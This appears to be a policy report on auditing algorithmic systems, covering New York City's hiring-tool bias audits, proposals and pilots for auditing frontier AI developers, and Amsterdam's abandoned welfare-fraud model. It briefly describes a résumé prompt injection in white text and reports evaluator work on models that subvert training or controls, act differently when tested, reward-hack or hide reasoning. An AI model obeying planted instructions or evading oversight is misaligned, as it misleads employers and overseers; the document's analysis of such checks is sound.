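The audit does not cover validity, which is whether a tool measures what the job requires. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would do very well on this audit, because every group would have about the same chance, but it would be useless for hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) treats validity as the basic question about any screening device under US civil rights law. Validity also affects how to read a low ratio. The employer has a good explanation if the tool selects fewer people from group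 B for a nursing job because fewer of them have a nursing licence, but not if the tool penalises employment gaps that have no bearing on the work.

The required calculations also omit age, disability and pregnancy. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to sex and race could have missed this bias.

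The audit also counts only people who applied. Suppose 100 more people in group B wanted the job but gave up when they saw they would have to record a video interview. Counting them would lower group B's selection rate to 42/300, or 14%, and its ratio to 0.47, assuming nobody in group A gave up. The required notice could also put some people off, and one aim of the law is to let job seekers avoid tools they distrust, so the audit may leave out the people most worried about the tool.

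### What a red team would find instead

No red-team exercise would reveal group B's disparity, because the disparity appears only when somebody adds up the results for hundreds of real applicants. The tool rejects 70% of group A and 79% of group B, so a single rejection in either group looks unremarkable.

A red team could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, but this might miss a disparity between groups. Suppose the tool ignores names and selects 10% of people with a long gap in employment and 35% of people without one. If 20% of group A and 56% of group B have such a gap, the tool will select 30% of group A and 21% of group B, yet the paired résumés will get identical scores. Testers might discover the penalty for gaps if they thought to look, but to measure its effect on each group they would also need to know how common gaps are among real applicants, and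 a red team that collected this information and calculated the selection rates would be doing an audit.

Red-teamers could find other problems that the audit would miss. They might hide an instruction in white text on a résumé, telling a language model to recommend the candidate, or test whether a page of copied keywords beats a real career history. They could also try to get one applicant's details out of a chatbot, or check whether the application form works with a blind person's screen reader. If three of group A's 400 applicants cheated their way to an interview, the group's selection rate would rise by less than one percentage point, which is too little for anyone reading the audit to notice.

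### Why silence is hard to interpret

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study doesn't conclude from these figures, bad as they look, that the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives the tool's output. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a silent employer is breaking the law or has no duty under it. They list seven possible explanations, and the second column here applies the law and the rule to each.

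| Why an investigator might find nothing | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it to reduce its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
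| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the rule requires a clear and conspicuous place |

The true rate of compliance is uncertain because 373 of the 391 employers posted no audit, and the law may not have applied to all of those 373. If it applied to 10% of them, about a third of the employers required to publish an audit did so (18 of 55). If it applied to 80%, about 6% did (18 of 316). The study's data don't show which case is closer to the truth, and a regulator that only looks at websites couldn't tell either.

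This uncertainty also affects the published ratios, which probably make hiring tools look better than they are. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The maximum fine for not posting is about $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Employers with poor results therefore have a reason to withhold them, or to give the tool a little less weight so that the law no longer applies.

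Job seekers get little help from the documents that do exist. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same project, says that applicants can't be expected to find or use them. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would make audits easier to find but wouldn't explain why an employer had sent none. To explain that, every employer that uses scoring software would have to file a short statement, including its reasons if it thinks the law doesn't apply.

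### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest account outside the review is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

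The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the city's procedures and made test complaints to 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why.

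The reviewers also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already examined. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. One company may account for several of these. This is good evidence that the department's checks were weak, but it doesn't show how many employers that published nothing were breaking the law, because the 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers that had published something.

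In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when the council passed it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, use the city's technology office more and check audits more thoroughly. But it said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Relying on complaints suits this law poorly, because applicants rarely know enough to complain. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no proactive investigative powers, while Timko and Schmidt report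 that it allows proactive enforcement.

### Changes in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, the department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. This makes action under Local Law 144 more likely, but the same investigators are also needed for work on hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised prices.

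The duties appear unchanged. The Washington Legal Foundation's August summary, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), still lists the yearly audit, the published results and the notice to candidates. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules.

The law around the audit has changed more. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio has consequences only if somebody enforces discrimination law, and Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against practices with unequal effects. Some states are adding protections without copying New York's audit. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and it requires notice to employees. Connecticut will require notices from October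 2027. It won't require audits, but courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

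## Auditing the developers of the most capable AI models

The city's auditor can test the benefits assistant, but she will see very little of the frontier model it runs on or of how the model's developer manages it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, argues that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

The city would still need its own audit, because auditors of frontier developers look for problems such as stolen models or help with cyberattacks, not mistakes in local benefit rules.

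### Why auditors examine the whole company

Even an accurate audit of one AI model can misjudge the risk its developer poses. An auditor may find a company's best-known chatbot safe, but the company may also have an unreleased research model, a version with fewer restrictions for one large customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, any of which could be riskier. Its engineers may relax a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool soon after the audit. The chatbot may also refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but help with it in pieces when it is part of a larger system that calls other software.

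A company that guards its public interface well may still protect its model weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters, so red-team tests of those filters would no longer matter much. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

Under the proposal, auditors would therefore study the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware records can reveal activity the company did not mention. If a developer has 100,000 chips running for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its logs of training, research and customer use add up to 8.4 million, then 600,000 chip-days are missing. These could be idle time and repairs, but they would also be enough to run 20,000 chips for a month on an undisclosed model. This accounting is technically hard, and auditors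 doing a quick review will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

A governance review covers who can approve a release, how the company handles incidents and whether staff cut corners. It also helps the auditor decide how much to trust everything else she reads. A reassuring test report deserves less trust if interviews show that its writers were under pressure to meet a launch date.

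The argument for examining the whole company is persuasive, but auditors have no standard way to combine model tests, security reviews and interviews into one judgement, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The proposal calls for research on how to combine them.

### Which risks the audits would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model as frontier if it is no more than about a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

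1. deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with making weapons;
2. behaviour the developer did not intend, such as a system that permanently deletes important files;
3. failures of information security;
4. "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

For each kind, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

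The proposal compares this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The four categories cover all of them except incidents that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. This is a weak test for the harms that concern the city, because a discouraged claimant is unlikely to report an incident. The proposal also leaves out slow effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

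### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal's main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor verified rather than took on trust.

| Level | Time | Typical access | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters switched off; a limited set of internal documents; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
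| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; decision records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

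The costs are loose estimates, and the last three dates assumed that companies and funders would invest in the necessary methods soon.

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for hacking ability before letting staff use it. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, runs her own tests on one model for three weeks, and mostly takes the company's word that it applies the policy to its other models. She could find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or an obvious gap between the policy and the paperwork.

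At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of who approved the release, and confirms that the model she examined is the one customers use. These checks would detect carelessness or a company reporting only its best results, but not a model that the company left off its list of models.

An AAL-3 auditor sees every major training run as it happens and compares it with the computing records, which would make it hard for the company to hide a large model. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to deceive them and also tests the monitoring equipment. The proposal suggests that a future agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits.

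The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In December 2025 even AAL-1 was rare. Most outside evaluators had the same access as the public, and they usually examined a model once and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. One of the first AAL-1 assessments, according to the proposal, came in 2025, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

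The proposal's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess frontier models and would have more work if companies adopted the proposal. But the scale is useful even to readers who distrust these authors, because it makes auditors state their assumptions.

An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its system. Under the proposal, each report would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and any certificate would lapse when they change. A city shown such a report should ask its supplier whether the assistant still runs on the version the auditor examined.

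### What Anthropic agreed to

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These "embedded" evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

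Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

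Anthropic uses this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety without helping criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the confidential evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it.

METR's first reports under these terms, published on 5 November, show both the strength and the weakness of this approach. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reviews the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with AI automating AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing access might not have said so, so this is some evidence of METR's independence, though METR still agreed with Anthropic on the most important conclusion.

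The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, the fact that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

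Readers of that report therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This matters more than usual because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

Redaction had been less of a problem in METR's February and March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two reports addressed different questions, and the speed of a company's research is an especially sensitive subject. But deeper access may well produce more evidence that a company refuses to release.

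### What OpenAI agreed to

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI also has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

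The work at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. They plan to study the models in training, in formal tests and in everyday use by OpenAI's staff, and to examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Looking beyond formal tests is sensible because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated.

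Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week on-site project that is closer to an audit of OpenAI's testing than to a test of its models. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

| Evaluator and host | Team or duration | Main subject | Publication |
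|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from the company's models and how it develops them | Anthropic cannot veto conclusions but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert training or controls | Public reports, including an account of the limits on the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings go to the company and the public |

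NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. He thinks the pilot may well satisfy the weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

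By early December one of the evaluators, Apollo, was complaining too. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that Apollo's team might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. Apollo could say so because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Any organisation that hires an auditor should grant this right. Without it, the public might have read an inconclusive report a few months later and assumed that the evaluators had looked everywhere and found nothing.

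Transluce spent six weeks on one subject, which would fit the timescale of AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 and probably doesn't reach AAL-3, which requires several years of continuous monitoring and the authority to examine any part of the company.

### Who pays, and who can stop a release

Donations fund METR, although AI companies also give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack the newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

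That is at least $200 million a year from each company, or about 200 times the proposal's minimum estimate for an AAL-2 audit. The money may pay for much more than audits, but cost is evidently not what prevents Anthropic from buying a thorough audit.

Accenture is a second-party assessor because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies do other business together. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet these criteria because it is so large, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic said that the money should come from a common pool or from government, and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. The January proposal had called for progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026.

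None of this gives an outsider reliable power to stop a release. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke, whereas a bank supervisor works for the government. This is the weakest part of Amodei's comparison with banking. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report, which may delay a launch if the company is undecided but probably won't if it is determined to go ahead.

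Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. He quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. METR's reply, in effect, is to disclose the conflicts it can't remove. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't make an evaluator more willing to accuse a friend of negligence. The November disagreement over the warning threshold, which came after Gyges wrote, suggests that METR will contradict Anthropic at least on a moderate point. METR is not yet publicly known to have told a developer that a finished model is too dangerous to release.

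METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, which helps it recognise poor ones. But a mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of both. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a large and varied pool of auditors partly for this reason. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others, though its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

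### Yearly audits under Illinois law

A company can end a voluntary arrangement, so legislators have begun to require audits. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the law requires independent third parties to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year.

A yearly audit suits a developer's procedures better than its models. If a developer updates its main model every two months, an auditor who tests the current version once a year will examine one version in six. But the developer's procedures for approving releases, handling incidents and protecting model weights change more slowly, and the January proposal recommends checking such things once or twice a year. The Illinois requirement therefore makes most sense as an audit of how the company behaves, with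 separate tests whenever it releases a new model.

According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), the law follows similar legislation in California and New York. The next table shows how *Frontier AI Auditing* rates the coverage of its four risk categories in those two states' laws and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Risk | California and New York | EU code of practice |
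|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Not covered | Partly |

If Illinois copied the scope of the rules it drew on, an auditor could approve a developer without checking whether its chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves. Experience with the EU's platform audits also suggests that the value of such audits will depend heavily on who writes the criteria and who chooses the auditor.

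*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, describes other proposals: to let private "independent verification organizations" certify models, to set up a single testing body, and to have a government agency approve systems before release. Of these, only government approval would clearly give someone outside the company the power to block a release.

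### Whether auditors have anything solid to verify

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check accounts against rules that most of their profession accepts, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders often can't tell whether a model learned to behave well or only to pass the test.

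This objection applies much more to some audit questions than to others. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the right person approved a release and how well the company protects its model weights, but can't yet establish with confidence that a model that passed those tests is safe. Much of what AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits would verify is the company's conduct, so they could be worth having now, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof that the model is harmless.

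*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that no set of audit criteria is both accepted and sufficiently detailed. In the meantime, it proposes letting auditors choose their own methods and having them record in advance what they will measure and what would count as a failure. This prevents auditors from changing the standard after seeing the results, but the standard could still be wrong.

Cotra also thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, which conflicts with Anthropic's plan to show the evidence to evaluators and publish mainly their conclusions. METR's report on research speed supports her. When experts with full access disagree or are unsure what the evidence means, other researchers need to see it to work out a better method. Anthropic has good reason to withhold information that would help attackers. It has less reason to withhold information that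 would mainly help competitors, since the public bears the risk if the evaluators are wrong. Companies could publish some of that evidence once it has lost its commercial value.

Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, not just access, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said, as EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would at least let a second team check the first team's work for mistakes.

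### Harms to ordinary people

CDT worries that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring audits, which seem to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The second danger is that an audit could help an organization defend itself over harms the audit didn't examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a credible audit would reduce a business's legal risk by helping it show that it took reasonable care when it chose an AI system. This is fair for a business that did take care. But if the assistant wrongly discouraged carers, the city or its supplier could cite an audit of the underlying model that covered only hacking and weapons. Courts and regulators should give an audit weight only on the questions it covered.

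Affected communities have almost no part in these schemes. The announced work at Anthropic and OpenAI focuses on alignment, safeguards and the automation of research, and the evaluators are technical specialists. The January proposal says civil society experts could join audit teams and mentions consulting stakeholders on the criteria, but it doesn't give the people a system affects a defined role.

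One reason for this is that residents of a city can't be expected to judge whether a model is hiding its reasoning. Another is that the affected community of a model with hundreds of millions of users includes nearly everybody. Neither reason applies to choosing what to audit. People who became dependent on a chatbot, or whose child did, know things about that harm that a specialist in model deception may not. A developer could pay a panel of such people to propose questions before each yearly audit, and the auditor could publish which questions she investigated and why she left out the rest.

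## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: what each check found

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city put it through almost every kind of check and then dropped it. In June 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project. The main article is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics.

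The city gave the journalists its code, its documents and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### What the model did

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Investigations can delay money that applicants badly need, and more than half find nothing wrong. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the first screening and reduce the number of investigations, with a larger share of them justified. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

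The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The final version did not use nationality, sex or age.

### Internal assessments and outside reviews

City officials assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, its use of AI and its information security. For human rights, they used the questionnaire from the Dutch pilots described earlier. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, the assessments showed how far the city could reduce each risk and what would remain. The city also planned that after the model flagged an application, one employee would check the flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

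The city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project. The consultancy Deloitte also approved it, under a €35,000 contract. The journalists don't report what Deloitte examined or which criteria it used, so its approval provides little assurance.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, read the documentation in February 2023 and objected that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He seems to have been the only reviewer to raise this. Such discrimination is hard to test for because every subdivision leaves fewer people in each group. The city went ahead with its pilot despite his objection.

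### Bias tests on past applications

In May 2022 the city's analytics team tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

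Other definitions of fairness give different answers. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who did not need investigating, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, what share did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

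The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the gap looks much larger on the third measure, where non-Dutch applicants fare 70% worse. On the fourth, Dutch applicants fare worse. An impact ratio like the one New York City requires would use only the first row.

The team also tested the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a process. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. This was the only check of the existing process, and without it the city could have compared its model only with a standard of perfect fairness.

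### Reweighting the data

To correct the bias against migrants, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. Each non-Western problem case would count as 50/60 (0.83) of a case and each clean one as 50/40 (1.25), giving that group a weighted problem rate of 50%. Reversing the weights for the Western group gives it the same rate. The model is then less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of a faulty application.

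This worked on past applications. The model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In spring 2023, the city stated in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the journalists found that a gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. The city later said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so this finding came only from outsiders.

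Reweighting also widened the gap on the fourth measure in the table. Some conflict between fairness measures is unavoidable when the true rate of problems differs between groups. Suppose a model finds half the problem cases in each of the invented groups above and wrongly flags 15 people in each. It is perfectly fair by the city's measure, but 15 of its 45 flags in the non-Western group are wrong (33%), compared with 15 of its 35 flags in the Western group (43%).

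### The council that represented benefit recipients

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had asked the city to stop the experiment before any of these results existed. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, staff presented the model's purpose, data and variables to the council in late 2021 and answered questions. The council made its request in writing in March 2022, after two more meetings.

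Some of the council's objections were about fairness. It said that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the city removed age and reduced the number of variables. Other objections were about the model's purpose, and changing the variables could not resolve them. The council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data this way when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it worried about the city using algorithms on residents without democratic control. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead.

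A model that never made a mistake would mostly remove the fear of wrongful investigation, but the council could still object to the city scoring every applicant to catch a few. Council member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the demand that recipients document every change in their lives, and the city's distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

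The 3% figure makes the proportionality argument look stronger than it is, because Smart Check looked for honest errors as well as fraud, and caseworkers already read every application. But it was up to elected politicians to decide whether the gain justified the intrusion, and the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the city was informing councillors rather than asking them.

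The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. In its decision, the municipality cited an evaluation that had found the arrangement did not work properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It did not mention Smart Check. It promised a replacement and said it would consult organisations representing benefit recipients in the meantime.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023 (accounts of the exact dates differ) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Flags could now lead to real investigations. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right, and its bias had changed direction.

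| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, past data | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Nearly equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The city gives a more favourable account, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published the underlying totals. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which would have left the city with no direct comparison. However, the main article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model.

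Both accounts of the model's bias could be right. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.25%). Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.93 to 1.62, which includes 1, or no difference. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many men and twice as many women, the interval would just exclude 1.

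The city therefore needed to decide how much uncertainty it could accept. In an October 2023 report on algorithms in general, its audit office recommended that the executive discuss this with the city council. The executive agreed in its response, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), and promised proposals for the first half of 2024.

In early November 2023, De Zwart formally advised the city to end Smart Check. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In April 2024, the city council endorsed the decision to stop.

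### Why the results on past data did not carry over

The excess of flags fairly clearly came from a mismatch between the training data and the people being screened. By the city's own labels, more than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A threshold that suits the first group will flag far too many people in the second.

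Suppose a model catches 60% of problem cases and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 applications have problems, it makes 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so a quarter of its flags are wrong. If only 70 have problems, the same model makes 42 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so 82% are wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

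The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and the journalists don't claim to know the cause. Reweighting corrects for a pattern in one set of past cases, and the 2023 applicants may have been different. The sample was also small enough for chance to play a part. The labels may also be a cause, because the city admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation-worthy" was subjective. In the pilot, the model's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had. That may be a coincidence, but employees also judged which flags were wrong, so their biases could have affected both results.

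Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. A city can at least keep the consequences small by running a model like this one without letting its flags affect applicants, as Amsterdam had done with its first model. The city could have run the reweighted model the same way on new applications, while caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate. That would probably have revealed the excess of flags, and perhaps the reversal, before either affected anyone.

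### What adversarial testing could have added

The city's register entry lists a security scan but no red-teaming. A red team could have tested whether applicants could lower their scores. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so anyone with a copy can work out which answer to change. Suppose an applicant's contributions total 0.40, which converts to a score of 0.60, high enough to be flagged. If she understates her savings and reduces the total by 0.20, her score falls to 0.55, just below the threshold. The red team could have measured how often such a lie worked and identified which inputs the city could check against its own records.

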